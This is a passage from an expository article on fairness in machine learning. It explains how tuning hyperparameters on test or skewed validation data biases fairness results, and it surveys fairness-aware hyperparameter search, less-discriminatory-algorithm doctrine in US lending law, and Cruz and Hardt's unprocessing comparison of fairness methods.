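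For each method, they trained nine configurations, with three learning rates and three levels of weight decay, a form of regularisation. They then selected a configuration by its validation accuracy, using seven different ways of weighting the groups:

accuracy(α) = Σ pᵍ^α × accuracy in group g / Σ pᵍ^α

Here pᵍ is the share of images in group g. At α = 1, each group is weighted in proportion to its size, so blond men get a weight of 0.9%. At α = 0, all four combinations of sex and hair colour are weighted equally, at 25% each. At α = −1, smaller groups get more weight, and the weight of blond men rises to about 91%. A configuration that misclassifies every blond man therefore loses less than one point of validation accuracy at α = 1 but can lose 91 points at α = −1.

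In their main comparison, Shrestha and colleagues tuned every method with equal weights for all groups. Average group accuracy on CelebA was 80.3% for an ordinary model and between 87.2% and 88.5% for three methods that use group labels during training: one gives small groups more weight, one concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and one gives more weight to images whose hair colour is hard to guess from sex alone. These three methods were also the most sensitive to how the validation data was weighted, and their accuracy on blond men changed greatly with the weighting. Two other methods were much less sensitive but did no better than the ordinary model.

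A published setting also failed to reproduce. The original paper on the Learning from Failure method fixed one hyperparameter at 0.7. With this value, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the others. They found that 0.1 gave the best balance.

Each configuration had only one training run on CelebA, so part of the variation may come from the random seed. The direction of the main result is still easy to explain, because a method that improves results for 0.86% of the images will not look useful on validation data where those images have little weight.

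This problem differs from the selection bias in the previous section. Researchers who tune on a separate sample with the same mix as the test set can get an unbiased test score, but they rely on knowledge of the mix that they might not have in practice. Tuning on the test set itself relies on the same knowledge and also biases the score.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, did the latter and explained why. Their work concerns misleading patterns in question answering, not groups of people. In one of their datasets, VQA-CP, models answer questions about images, and the common answers differ between training and test data. For questions about sports, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

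Clark and colleagues first train a simple model that uses only the misleading pattern. They then train the main model together with the simple one, so that the main model gains little from learning the pattern again. One version of the method adds a penalty that stops the main model from ignoring the simple one, and the strength of this penalty needs tuning. Clark and colleagues had no validation data with a similar change in answers, so they followed two earlier papers and tuned the penalty on the test set, which they called an important caveat.

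The paper also reports the method without the penalty, so readers can see how much the results depend on the tuned setting. The table gives test scores on each dataset's usual 0-to-100 scale.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Method without the penalty | Method with the tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 39.18 | 48.69 | 52.05 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 | 42.25 | 51.84 |
| TriviaQA-CP, questions about places | 41.23 | 41.15 | 47.77 |

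Clark and colleagues got about three-quarters of their improvement on VQA-CP without the tuned penalty, so the main result does not depend on tuning. On the other two datasets, this version of the method improved nothing until they added the penalty. They chose penalty strengths from 0.005 to 2.0 across all their experiments, so a single default value would not have worked everywhere.

Tuning on ordinary validation data would probably have led the researchers to drop the penalty. On the standard SQuAD development set, which lacks the adversarial version's misleading sentences, the penalty lowered the score from 80.39 to 75.94. The gains on the adversarial test are therefore evidence that a good setting exists, but not that someone could find it without the test answers.

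### Fitting a few numbers to held-out data

Another approach uses held-out data to enforce fairness during training. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extends the penalty method from the first section to several constraints, each with its own λ. A constraint might require the model to approve women at a rate of at least 80% of the overall approval rate. Each λ, called a multiplier, rises while the model violates its constraint and falls once the model satisfies it. Usually, the same training data determine both the model and the multipliers, so a flexible model can satisfy the constraints on those records but violate them on new ones.

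Cotter and colleagues treat the multipliers as hyperparameters. They use one half of the training data to adjust the model and the other half only to check the constraints and adjust the multipliers. If women's approval rate is too low in the second half, the multiplier for that constraint rises, which gives the constraint more weight when the model is adjusted on the first half.

The second half affects the model only through the multipliers, one per constraint. Cotter and colleagues prove that, for the theoretical versions of their method, the possible difference between violations on the second half and on new data depends on the number of constraints and records but not on the model's complexity.

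They tested simpler versions, without this guarantee, on four datasets. Two of the models were small neural networks deliberately made too complex for the data. The comparison method used all the training data for both purposes. The table shows results for one version, averaged over 100 random splits of the training data. The violation is for the most violated constraint on the test set, in percentage points.

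| Dataset | Constraints | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Test error, shared data | Test error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 8 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business Entity Resolution | 19 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

A negative violation means the model satisfied every constraint by some margin. Separate data clearly helped on three of the four datasets. On COMPAS, where each group's true positive rate could be at most 5% higher than the overall rate, the violation fell by 90%. But the error rate was higher, partly because the models were trained on half as many records.

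Using separate data did not help on the business dataset, where the task is to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same company. In the version shown, the model violated its constraints by 4.0 points even on the held-out half, so the main problem was satisfying them at all. In the other version, the violation was 0.3 points on the held-out half but 4.1 on the test set. There were 19 constraints, including one for each of 16 countries, so some probably depended on few records.

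### Training a whole network on held-out data

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained large networks to recognise faces and to detect diseases in chest X-rays. Such networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so men and women have nearly equal results there even without an intervention, and a penalty on the training gap has almost nothing to correct. In the X-ray training data, for example, the average gap between the sexes in area under the ROC curve was only 0.2 points.

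Cherepanova and colleagues responded by calculating the fairness penalty on held-out data and adjusting the network to reduce it. They report that fairness on the test set became worse in all cases and suggest that the networks had overfitted the held-out penalty. For the X-rays, these were the average gaps in area under the curve, in percentage points:

| Penalty on held-out data | Gap on the held-out data | Gap on the test set |
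|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal loss | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Equalized odds | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Disparate impact | 0.8 | 5.4 |

The gap grew on the test set and, slightly, on the held-out data. If a network had overfitted this gap, it should have shrunk on the held-out data. Cherepanova and colleagues also suggest that the penalties were poor substitutes for the metric being measured, which fits these figures better. A network can have equal average losses for men and women and still rank one sex's X-rays less accurately. The network may also have overfitted the penalty itself, but showing this would require the penalty's value on both sets.

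The test set also has only 234 images, compared with about 44,700 held out. Even the ordinary network's gap rose from 0.7 to 4.7 points. About 105 of the test images show women. If 15 of those women had a particular disease and the true area under the curve was 80%, the measured value would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the differences between the penalties could easily be noise.

The face recognition results do not fully support the claim either. The test gap between men and women was 4.8 points without a penalty. It rose to 6.0 with a medium penalty but fell to 4.3 with a weak one. A strong penalty reduced it to 3.2, but only because the network barely worked, recognising 16% of men and 12.8% of women.

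The clearest failure in the paper came from a different intervention, which trained the larger of two face recognition networks to separate women's faces more strongly. The gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people who were not in it. An analyst who validated on people in the training data would have chosen this intervention, even though it made results less equal for other people.

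### Why the two approaches gave different results

Both teams used held-out data to enforce fairness. Cotter and colleagues used it to set between four and 19 multipliers, while Cherepanova and colleagues used it to adjust all the weights of a large network. When a network learns directly from held-out records, they become training data, and the network can overfit them.

The teams also tried to equalise different quantities. The multipliers responded to the actual constraint, such as a difference in approval rates, and the test measured the same constraint. Cherepanova and colleagues penalised differences in loss or predicted probability, then measured differences in ranking or recognition. Their penalty could therefore reduce the differences it targeted without improving the reported metric.

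The results are compatible, but they leave open whether separate multipliers would work for very large networks. A multiplier only changes how much weight a constraint gets on the training half. If a network satisfies every constraint there because it has memorised the records, raising the multiplier may change little. Cotter and colleagues found the greatest benefit for the most complex networks in their simulations, but those networks had only 100 hidden units.

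### How common is selection on the test set?

None of these studies counts how many fairness papers choose their settings on the test set, and no audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to either. Schelter and colleagues examined one benchmark's code. Shrestha and colleagues cite three papers as examples of tuning on the test distribution, and Clark and colleagues name two earlier papers whose practice they followed.

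In a more recent example, *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) splits each dataset into equal training and test halves and tries 100 random configurations. Among those with similar losses on both halves, it keeps the one with the lowest test loss. This selection is based on predictive loss and comes before any fairness intervention, so it probably affects the fairness results less than selecting by a fairness metric would.

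A proper count would require reading code as well as papers, since others found the error in Friedler and colleagues' benchmark only by inspecting its code. Qian and colleagues did a similar check on a simpler question, counting how many of 32 papers used multiple training runs.

The size of the effect on fairness is also unknown. Fregonara and colleagues measured only predictive performance. Measuring the effect on fairness would require running one search, picking one configuration by its fairness gap on the validation data and another by its gap on the test data, and evaluating both on a third sample with enough people from the smaller group to estimate the gap reliably. This would be impossible on German Credit, which has only 190 customers aged 25 or under to divide among all the samples.

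## Search methods that optimise a fairness metric on purpose

Choosing a configuration by its fairness score inflates that score but can also produce a fairer model. If many configurations are about equally accurate but differ in fairness, an analyst who looks only at accuracy will usually miss the fairer ones, so searching for them is itself a fairness intervention.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

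The bank's loan model makes 202 mistakes on its 1,000 borrowers, refusing 120 who repaid and approving 82 who defaulted. Suppose a second model approves six more of group B's repayers and six fewer of group A's. It also makes 202 mistakes, but the gap in true positive rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 1, and the disparate impact ratio rises from 0.66 to 0.72. When many models have similar accuracy but make different mistakes, researchers call this model multiplicity.

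Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained thousands of configurations on the Adult dataset. One was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate configuration and only 0.8% less accurate. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, compared random forests that predict re-arrest. One had an accuracy of 0.69 and an unfairness score of 0.13, and another had an accuracy of 0.67 and an unfairness score of 0.04. Both teams picked their examples from plots of many models, so the differences would probably be smaller on new data.

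Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They trained thousands of models on samples of 3,000 records and tested each model on the full dataset its sample came from, so little of the variation was noise from a small test set. The demographic parity difference often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Lenders train on far more records, so their models probably vary less.

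Tuning works with any type of model and any fairness metric, and most companies that build models already do it. Unlike group-specific thresholds, it doesn't require the bank to know an applicant's group when deciding on an application.

### Bayesian optimisation with a fairness limit

Grid search ignores what earlier configurations have shown. Bayesian optimisation uses those results to decide what to try next. Perrone and colleagues adapt it to find the most accurate configuration with a fairness gap no larger than a limit ε:

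1. Train five random configurations and measure the validation error f and the fairness gap c of each.
2. Fit two Gaussian processes, one to the errors and one to the gaps. These are statistical models that predict a value for every untried configuration and state how uncertain the prediction is.
3. If no configuration has met the limit yet, choose the one most likely to meet it. Otherwise, choose the one with the highest constrained expected improvement (cEI).
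4. Train the chosen configuration, measure it and update both Gaussian processes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then return the most accurate configuration that meets the limit.

The constrained expected improvement of a configuration x is

cEI(x) = E[max(0, f_best − f(x))] × P(c(x) ≤ ε)

Here f_best is the lowest error among the configurations that have met the limit. The first factor is the expected reduction in error, counting a worse result as zero. If the predicted error is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this factor equals σ[zΦ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (f_best − μ)/σ, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The second factor is the probability that the configuration meets the limit.

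Suppose the best fair configuration so far has an error of 0.20 and the limit is 0.05. The search compares two candidates:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.20 ± 0.02 |
| Predicted fairness gap | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Expected reduction in error | 0.0217 | 0.0080 |
| Probability of meeting the limit | 7% | 69% |
| cEI | 0.0014 | 0.0055 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would try candidate 1, which is probably more accurate. The constrained version tries candidate 2.

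With a limit of 0.05 on the demographic parity difference, the method found a good random forest for Adult five times faster than random search. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation sometimes found no configuration within the limit. Perrone and colleagues also tuned linear models with a limit of 0.1 and compared them with dedicated fairness interventions. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, the tuned models had lower errors than two in-processing methods but higher errors than a third one (17.5% against 16.4% on Adult).

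These are all validation results, because Perrone and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for validation, leaving no test set. The German Credit validation set has 300 customers. If a third of them belong to the smaller group and a model approves 80% of each group, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the stricter limit. A configuration with a true gap of 0.10 would then meet that limit about 15% of the time, and a search may try 100 configurations, so some could pass by chance. The comparison of search speeds is still useful, but a bank should not expect the gap among its future applicants to be below 0.05.

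### Which hyperparameters matter most

Perrone and colleagues also measured how much each hyperparameter contributed to the variation in the demographic parity difference, using 1,000 random configurations for each model type and dataset. Maximum tree depth mattered most for random forests, the initial learning rate for neural networks and regularisation strength for linear models. For XGBoost, either a regularisation penalty or the number of trees mattered most.

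All of these affect how closely a model can fit its training data. Perrone and colleagues suggest that a model with less freedom relies less on group membership and related attributes. In a linear model, for example, stronger regularisation shrinks the weight on the sensitive attribute, so that attribute has less effect on predictions.

Extreme regularisation shrinks every weight to zero, so the model gives everyone the same prediction, as OmniFair's models did on LSAC and ACSP. A search that optimises fairness therefore also needs an accuracy requirement. Monjezi and colleagues found that hyperparameter rankings can change between slightly different versions of a dataset, so the ranking is probably most useful for deciding which ranges to search widely.

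### How Fairband divides its budget

Fairband, by Cruz and colleagues, saves computing time by dropping weak configurations early. It extends Hyperband, a search method that trains many configurations on a small part of the training data, keeps the best third, and trains those again on three times as much data. Starting with many configurations leaves little data for each, while starting with few may miss good ones. Hyperband therefore runs five series, called brackets, that start with different numbers of configurations. The table shows how many configurations Hyperband trains on each share of the data.

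| Bracket | 1.2% of data | 3.7% | 11% | 33% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 34 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 5 |

A full run tries 143 configurations for about the cost of training 24 models on all the data. Hyperband ranks configurations by accuracy alone, while Fairband uses

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness

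where both measures run from 0 to 1. The analyst can fix α or let Fairband recalculate it after each round:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy) + 0.5

If the current configurations have an average accuracy of 0.8 and an average fairness of 0.4, α is 0.3. Fairness then gets 70% of the weight, which pushes the search towards fairer models.

The method only works if configurations that offer a good trade-off on a small part of the data still do so on all of it. On a dataset of bank account applications, fairness dropped sharply and accuracy rose during the first bracket, so early fairness scores predicted final fairness poorly. They were more useful for ranking configurations, since the share of configurations on the Pareto front rose from round to round.

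### How much of the gain reached the test data

Cruz and colleagues report that Fairband with automatic α improved fairness by 92.9% and reduced accuracy by 7.3% compared with Hyperband, averaged over the test data of four datasets. They score fairness out of 100 by how equal the groups' true positive rates are (Donors Choose and Adult) or how equal their false positive rates are (COMPAS and bank accounts). The paper also gives validation scores, so readers can calculate how much of each gain carried over to the test data.

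| Dataset | Fairband, validation | Fairband, test | Hyperband, validation | Hyperband, test | Share of gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose (school funding) | 97.9 | 87.3 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 76% |
| Adult | 95.6 | 93.9 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 96% |
| COMPAS | 97.0 | 41.6 | 17.7 | 24.1 | 22% |
| Bank account applications | 69.7 | 74.9 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 107% |

Fairband's models were fairer than Hyperband's on every test set, so tuning for fairness worked. But on three datasets, Fairband's models were less fair on the test data than on the validation data. Hyperband, which did not select for fairness, had no such drop on any dataset. Selection bias from tuning would produce this pattern. The bias was negligible on the bank data, with 500,000 records, and severe on COMPAS, the smallest dataset. Reporting only validation scores would have put the fairness gain on COMPAS at 79 points,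 when it was 17.5 on the test data.

Cruz and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to the dataset's size and to a strict 2% limit on the overall false positive rate, which they set using the validation data. Suppose 300 people in each of two groups were not re-arrested. At 2%, each group has six false positives, and adding one to one group and removing one from the other lowers the ratio between them from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. At 10%, each group has 30, and the same change lowers the ratio only to 29/31, or 0.94. A later paper, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), used a 10% limit, and Fairband's fairness on COMPAS fell only from 95.8 to 90.0.

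The later paper's main result, also measured on test data, comes from the bank data, where the task is to detect fraudulent applications. Fairness between age groups rose by 111%, from 35.2 to 74.2, while the share of fraud detected fell by 6%, from 68.4% to 64.0%. According to the 2021 paper, the bank would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month than with Hyperband's model.

### Fairness without a loss of accuracy

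Whereas Perrone and colleagues limit unfairness and maximise accuracy, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, set a minimum accuracy and maximise fairness. On each dataset, they trained ordinary neural networks with 96 hyperparameter settings and picked the most accurate one on a development (validation) set. They combined the same 96 settings with ten intervention factors, giving 960 configurations for each of two in-processing methods. From these, they picked the fairest configuration that was at least as accurate as the chosen ordinary network on the development set.

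On the test data, the method that uses an adversary reduced the gap in positive predictions between white and non-white defendants in COMPAS from 14.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.4%. That is about nine more correct predictions among the 1,444 people in the test set and could easily be chance, but the fall in the gap is too large for that. On Adult, the gap between men and women fell from 18.4 to 14.9 points, and accuracy rose from 85.4% to 85.6%.

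Islam and colleagues offer two explanations. A fairness penalty can act as regularisation and reduce overfitting, or it can shift errors between groups without adding any, as in the example of the two loan models. The fair methods also had ten times as many configurations to choose from, which may have helped their accuracy.

A search that used less compute was less reliable. Islam and colleagues kept the ordinary network's settings and varied only the ten intervention factors. On COMPAS, a method that penalises differences between overlapping groups, such as Black women and white men, looked fairer than the ordinary network on the development set. On the test set, it was slightly less fair by the measure it penalised, and the gap between men and women grew from 23.4 to 24.4 points.

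The paper reports that the full search improved every fairness metric, but on the Adult dataset, the method with the penalty on overlapping groups increased the gap for nationality from 6.0 to 6.5 points while reducing the gaps for gender and race.

### When one fairness metric improves and another gets worse

An improvement on the tuned metric can be misleading even if it holds on test data, because the model may have become less fair by a different metric. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) presents ManyFairHPO, a search method built to reveal such conflicts. It optimises a measure of predictive performance and four fairness metrics together. People then use the resulting Pareto front to decide how much each metric should count.

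Robertson and colleagues measure a conflict between metrics A and B by searching once for each. They then compare the two Pareto fronts, using B as the fairness metric for both:

contrast = H_B(front from optimising B) − H_B(front from optimising A)

H_B is the share of the performance-fairness plot that the front covers, from 0 to 1. A contrast near 0 means that optimising A also optimises B. For random forests on Adult, the contrast reached 0.337 between equal true positive rates and an individual fairness metric, which checks whether people with the same recorded outcome get the same prediction. The conflicts differed between datasets, so an analyst can't look them up in advance.

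One of their examples uses data on law school applicants. Robertson and colleagues compared two random forests with similar error rates, one chosen for demographic parity and one for individual fairness:

| | Chosen for demographic parity | Chosen for individual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Gap in acceptance rates between groups | 18 points | 23 points |

A study that reported only demographic parity would show a five-point improvement. But the first model also accepted more Black applicants labelled as unqualified in the data, by two percentage points according to Robertson and colleagues. The true figure must be higher. Only 1% of Black applicants are labelled as qualified, so at least four of the five additional points must come from those labelled as unqualified.

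Robertson and colleagues warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the additional students struggle and their results strengthen the prejudice the policy was meant to counter. The size of this risk depends on the labels, which come from first-year grades and may reflect unequal schooling.

The two teams disagree about how to handle several metrics at once. Perrone and colleagues prefer to set limits in advance so that the search can concentrate on configurations that meet them. In their test, two methods that explored the whole Pareto front found better fronts overall but worse models within the limit. Robertson and colleagues object that people rarely know in advance which limits are achievable or which metrics conflict. Setting limits first makes sense for a lender with a fixed policy, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar dataset will learn more from the whole front.

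With either approach, someone still has to decide what fairness should mean. Weerts and colleagues consider automated search useful, but they conclude that fairness cannot be automated and that treating it purely as an optimisation problem can have harmful side effects. A hyperparameter search will not reveal, for example, that the re-arrests in the COMPAS data partly reflect policing.

### Less discriminatory algorithms in US law

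In the United States, the existence of a fairer model with the same accuracy can be evidence that the model in use discriminates illegally. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how such a case proceeds. A rejected loan applicant first shows that the lender approves one group less often than another. The lender can reply that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative that meets this need equally well with a smaller disparity.

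Model multiplicity suggests that such alternatives often exist. Legal scholars and advocacy groups therefore argue that companies should look for them before using a model, since they control training and can compare many versions. The same argument applies to hiring and housing.

Critics reply that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be a little fairer. The law is unclear about how much effort or cost is reasonable. As Hays and colleagues recount, the US housing department wrote in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it wrote that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

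Laufer and colleagues raise the more basic problem that scores on known data can't settle whether an alternative model is better. By the time of a lawsuit, both sides know the data used to build the model and the applicants it has since evaluated. Someone could then write a rule that approves exactly the people in the original data who repaid, and everyone in the later data. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but no lender could use it. More realistic models can also fit known data too closely, and no clear line separates them from this extreme case.

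A new test set would normally expose such a model, but the person proposing the alternative could have seen any data the court has. Accuracy is especially hard to check because lenders learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that courts judge how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants. Courts could consider, for example, whether it is much more complex than the original, since simpler models tend to generalise better to new data. This gives courts more discretion than a numerical test would, but a numerical test on known data would reward the d-hacking that Black, Gillis and Hall describe.

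They also show that finding a less discriminatory model of a given quality is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They do not think this excuses companies from searching, because simple methods can find improvements even if they miss the best possible model. In some of their experiments, generating random alternatives reduced disparity on new data, sometimes without lowering the model's quality.

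### When a company can stop searching

In a paper first released in December 2025, Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop searching. The company sets a threshold γ, equal to the cost of training one more model divided by the value it places on a one-unit reduction in disparity. It then trains models until it can prove that the expected benefit of another one is below γ.

Suppose the company has trained t models, and the smallest disparity it has measured is u. Another model can reduce this by at most u. The expected gain is therefore no more than u times the chance that the next model beats all the earlier ones. Hays and colleagues prove an upper limit on that chance, which gives

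expected gain ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here δ is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong at any point in the search. Because the limit holds at every step, the company can check it after each model without weakening the guarantee. With u = 10 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next is better | Highest expected gain (percentage points) |
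|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 |
| 500 | 1.8% | 0.18 |

If training a model costs $100 and the company values a one-point reduction at $500, γ is 0.2 points and the search ends after about 450 models. The rule is cautious because it allows for the next better model having no disparity. In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the true gain from another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. The rule often continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and even longer on the mortgage data.

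The guarantee holds only if the company's data are a random sample of the people on whom it will use the model, and the company knows which group each person belongs to. It therefore doesn't cover a case like the one Black, Gillis and Hall tested, in which models trained in California had larger gaps in Tennessee. The company must also fix its training procedure in advance and draw each model independently. It can choose hyperparameters at random, but it cannot use earlier results to choose the next configuration, which rules out Bayesian optimisation.

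With a limited sample, the rule also assumes that selection bias from tuning does not shrink as the search continues. This is usually reasonable, but it does not make the chosen model's measured disparity accurate. If 50 configurations all have a true gap of 10 points and the best shows a gap of only 1 point by luck, the rule would limit the expected gain from another model to 0.13 points. This limit is correct because another model would not help, but the chosen model's true gap is still 10 points. A certificate that the search was sufficient should therefore come with a separate measurement of the chosen model's disparity.

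### What lenders do

Few lenders search this systematically. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. All interviewees at regulated lenders described a team responsible for fair lending. Most who described how they look for alternative models used "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. Several thought this method no longer worked for complex models. A few described searches that train thousands of candidates and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the best.

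Companies varied widely in how much performance loss they would accept. Some accepted none, and one interviewee described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the area under the ROC curve as meaningful. Differences that small are far below the sampling error of most test sets, so refusing any loss can mean rejecting a fairer model because of noise. Another interviewee asked why a company would let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but not accept a similar loss to reduce disparities.

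The law bars lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and many lenders avoid fairness interventions that use such attributes during training. Some were comfortable with group data as long as it was used only to choose among finished models, so a lender's lawyers may accept tuning when they would reject other interventions.

At many lenders, the people who build models cannot see group data or even the results of fairness tests. One company gives its model builders a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because 150 runs could indirectly reveal demographic information. The limit also reduces the risk of selection bias, because model builders see fewer fairness scores.

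Outside mortgage lending, lenders often lack data on race and estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates add to the uncertainty of any measured gap, and a larger sample does not remove them. The study did not cover small lenders, and Black, Bogen and colleagues note that its participants are not representative of the industry.

### The law after the changes of 2025 and 2026

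Federal agencies have withdrawn much of their support for disparate impact claims, but the statutes behind those claims remain. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, said it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. An executive order then suggested that disparate impact liability violates the Constitution. The bureau has since removed this liability from Regulation B, its rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

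Black, Bogen and colleagues point out that the new rule does not settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in housing in 2015. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a court decision, so private lawsuits remain possible.

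The effect on lenders could still be large, because interviewees said regulators' examinations drove their searches more than the risk of lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the bureau changed Regulation B, so they cannot show whether lenders have since cut back on these searches.

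## How unequal tuning distorts comparisons between methods

A comparison between two methods can mislead even when the test set is untouched, because researchers may have tuned one method under better conditions than the other.

### Four ways to favour one method

Suppose the bank's analyst compares two identical methods, each with the six configurations from the first section. She tunes the first for the disparate impact ratio and picks configuration 6, which had a ratio of 0.89 on the test set. She tunes the second for accuracy and picks configuration 1, which had a ratio of 0.66 on the validation set. The first method looks much fairer only because she tuned the two methods for different metrics.

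Trying more configurations for one method than for another has a similar effect. Suppose the true demographic parity differences of both methods' configurations average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the validation set is large enough to rank them correctly. The best of 50 configurations will have a demographic parity difference of about 0.055, and the best of five about 0.077. Unlike selection bias from tuning, this advantage will persist on new data, because the model chosen from 50 configurations really is fairer. But it would be a mistake to credit the method for an advantage that comes from the larger search.

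The methods may also start from different base models. If a penalty lowers the accuracy of gradient-boosted trees from 0.82 to 0.80, and group thresholds lower the accuracy of a logistic regression from 0.78 to 0.77, comparing 0.80 with 0.77 will favour the penalty, although the thresholds reduce accuracy less.

Finally, the methods may remove different amounts of unfairness. Suppose group thresholds that fully equalise error rates give an accuracy of 0.76, while a penalty that leaves a gap of 0.05 gives 0.78. With the same gap of 0.05, the thresholds might reach 0.79.

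### A test of seven years of claims

Hundreds of papers have proposed improvements on the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier comparisons were confounded by differences in the base models and in the gap between groups that each method left. They tested the thresholds against five other fairness interventions, combined with four types of model. Each researcher had a stake in the result, since Hardt co-developed the threshold method and Cruz co-developed FairGBM, one of its rivals.

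| Fairness intervention | When it acts | Models combined with it | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Before training | All four | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Before training | All four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | During training | All four | 4 |
| Grid search reduction | During training | All except neural networks | 3 |
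| FairGBM | During training | Gradient boosting | 1 |

For each of the 20 pairings, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, or 1,000 models per experiment. They ran the experiment on the five census tasks of Ding and colleagues with four racial groups, again with only the two largest, and once on MEPS, the medical survey. The 11 experiments produced 11,000 models. For the census tasks, they used 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

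To compare methods at the same level of fairness, they needed thresholds that leave a chosen gap r. Their relaxed constraint is

P(approve | group a, outcome y) − P(approve | group b, outcome y) ≤ r

for every pair of groups and both outcomes. In other words, the equalized odds difference may be at most r. The bank's loan model, with gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, already satisfies the constraint at r = 0.10.

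Moving a group's threshold traces a curve of false positive rates against true positive rates. Choosing at random between two thresholds can also reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, gives one point for each group that together minimise the total loss from errors, with no two groups differing by more than r in either rate. At r = 0, all groups must share one point, which often requires random decisions for some people. In one example from the paper, r = 0.05 was enough to avoid random decisions.

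### Unprocessing step by step

Cruz and Hardt still had to deal with the different base models. Their solution, unprocessing, removes the effect of a fairness constraint from a model's decisions while keeping its scores. The full procedure is:

1. Train the 1,000 models on the training set.
2. Unprocess every model: on the validation set, give each group the threshold that makes the model most accurate, with no limit on the fairness gap.
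3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness.
4. Using the validation set again, find group thresholds for this one model at r = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, up to the gap it has without any limit.
5. On the test set, compare these versions with all 1,000 original models.

An invented example shows why step 2 helps:

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
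|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B, trained with a fairness penalty | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| B after unprocessing | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| A with group thresholds at r = 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

Model A is initially more accurate and model B is fairer, so neither beats the other. Unprocessing B shows that its scores are slightly less informative than A's. Applying a separate threshold for each group to A's scores then gives a model that is as fair as B and more accurate.

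### Why the most accurate model was enough

On every dataset, the most accurate model, given a separate decision threshold for each group, matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. On all five census tasks, that model used gradient boosting.

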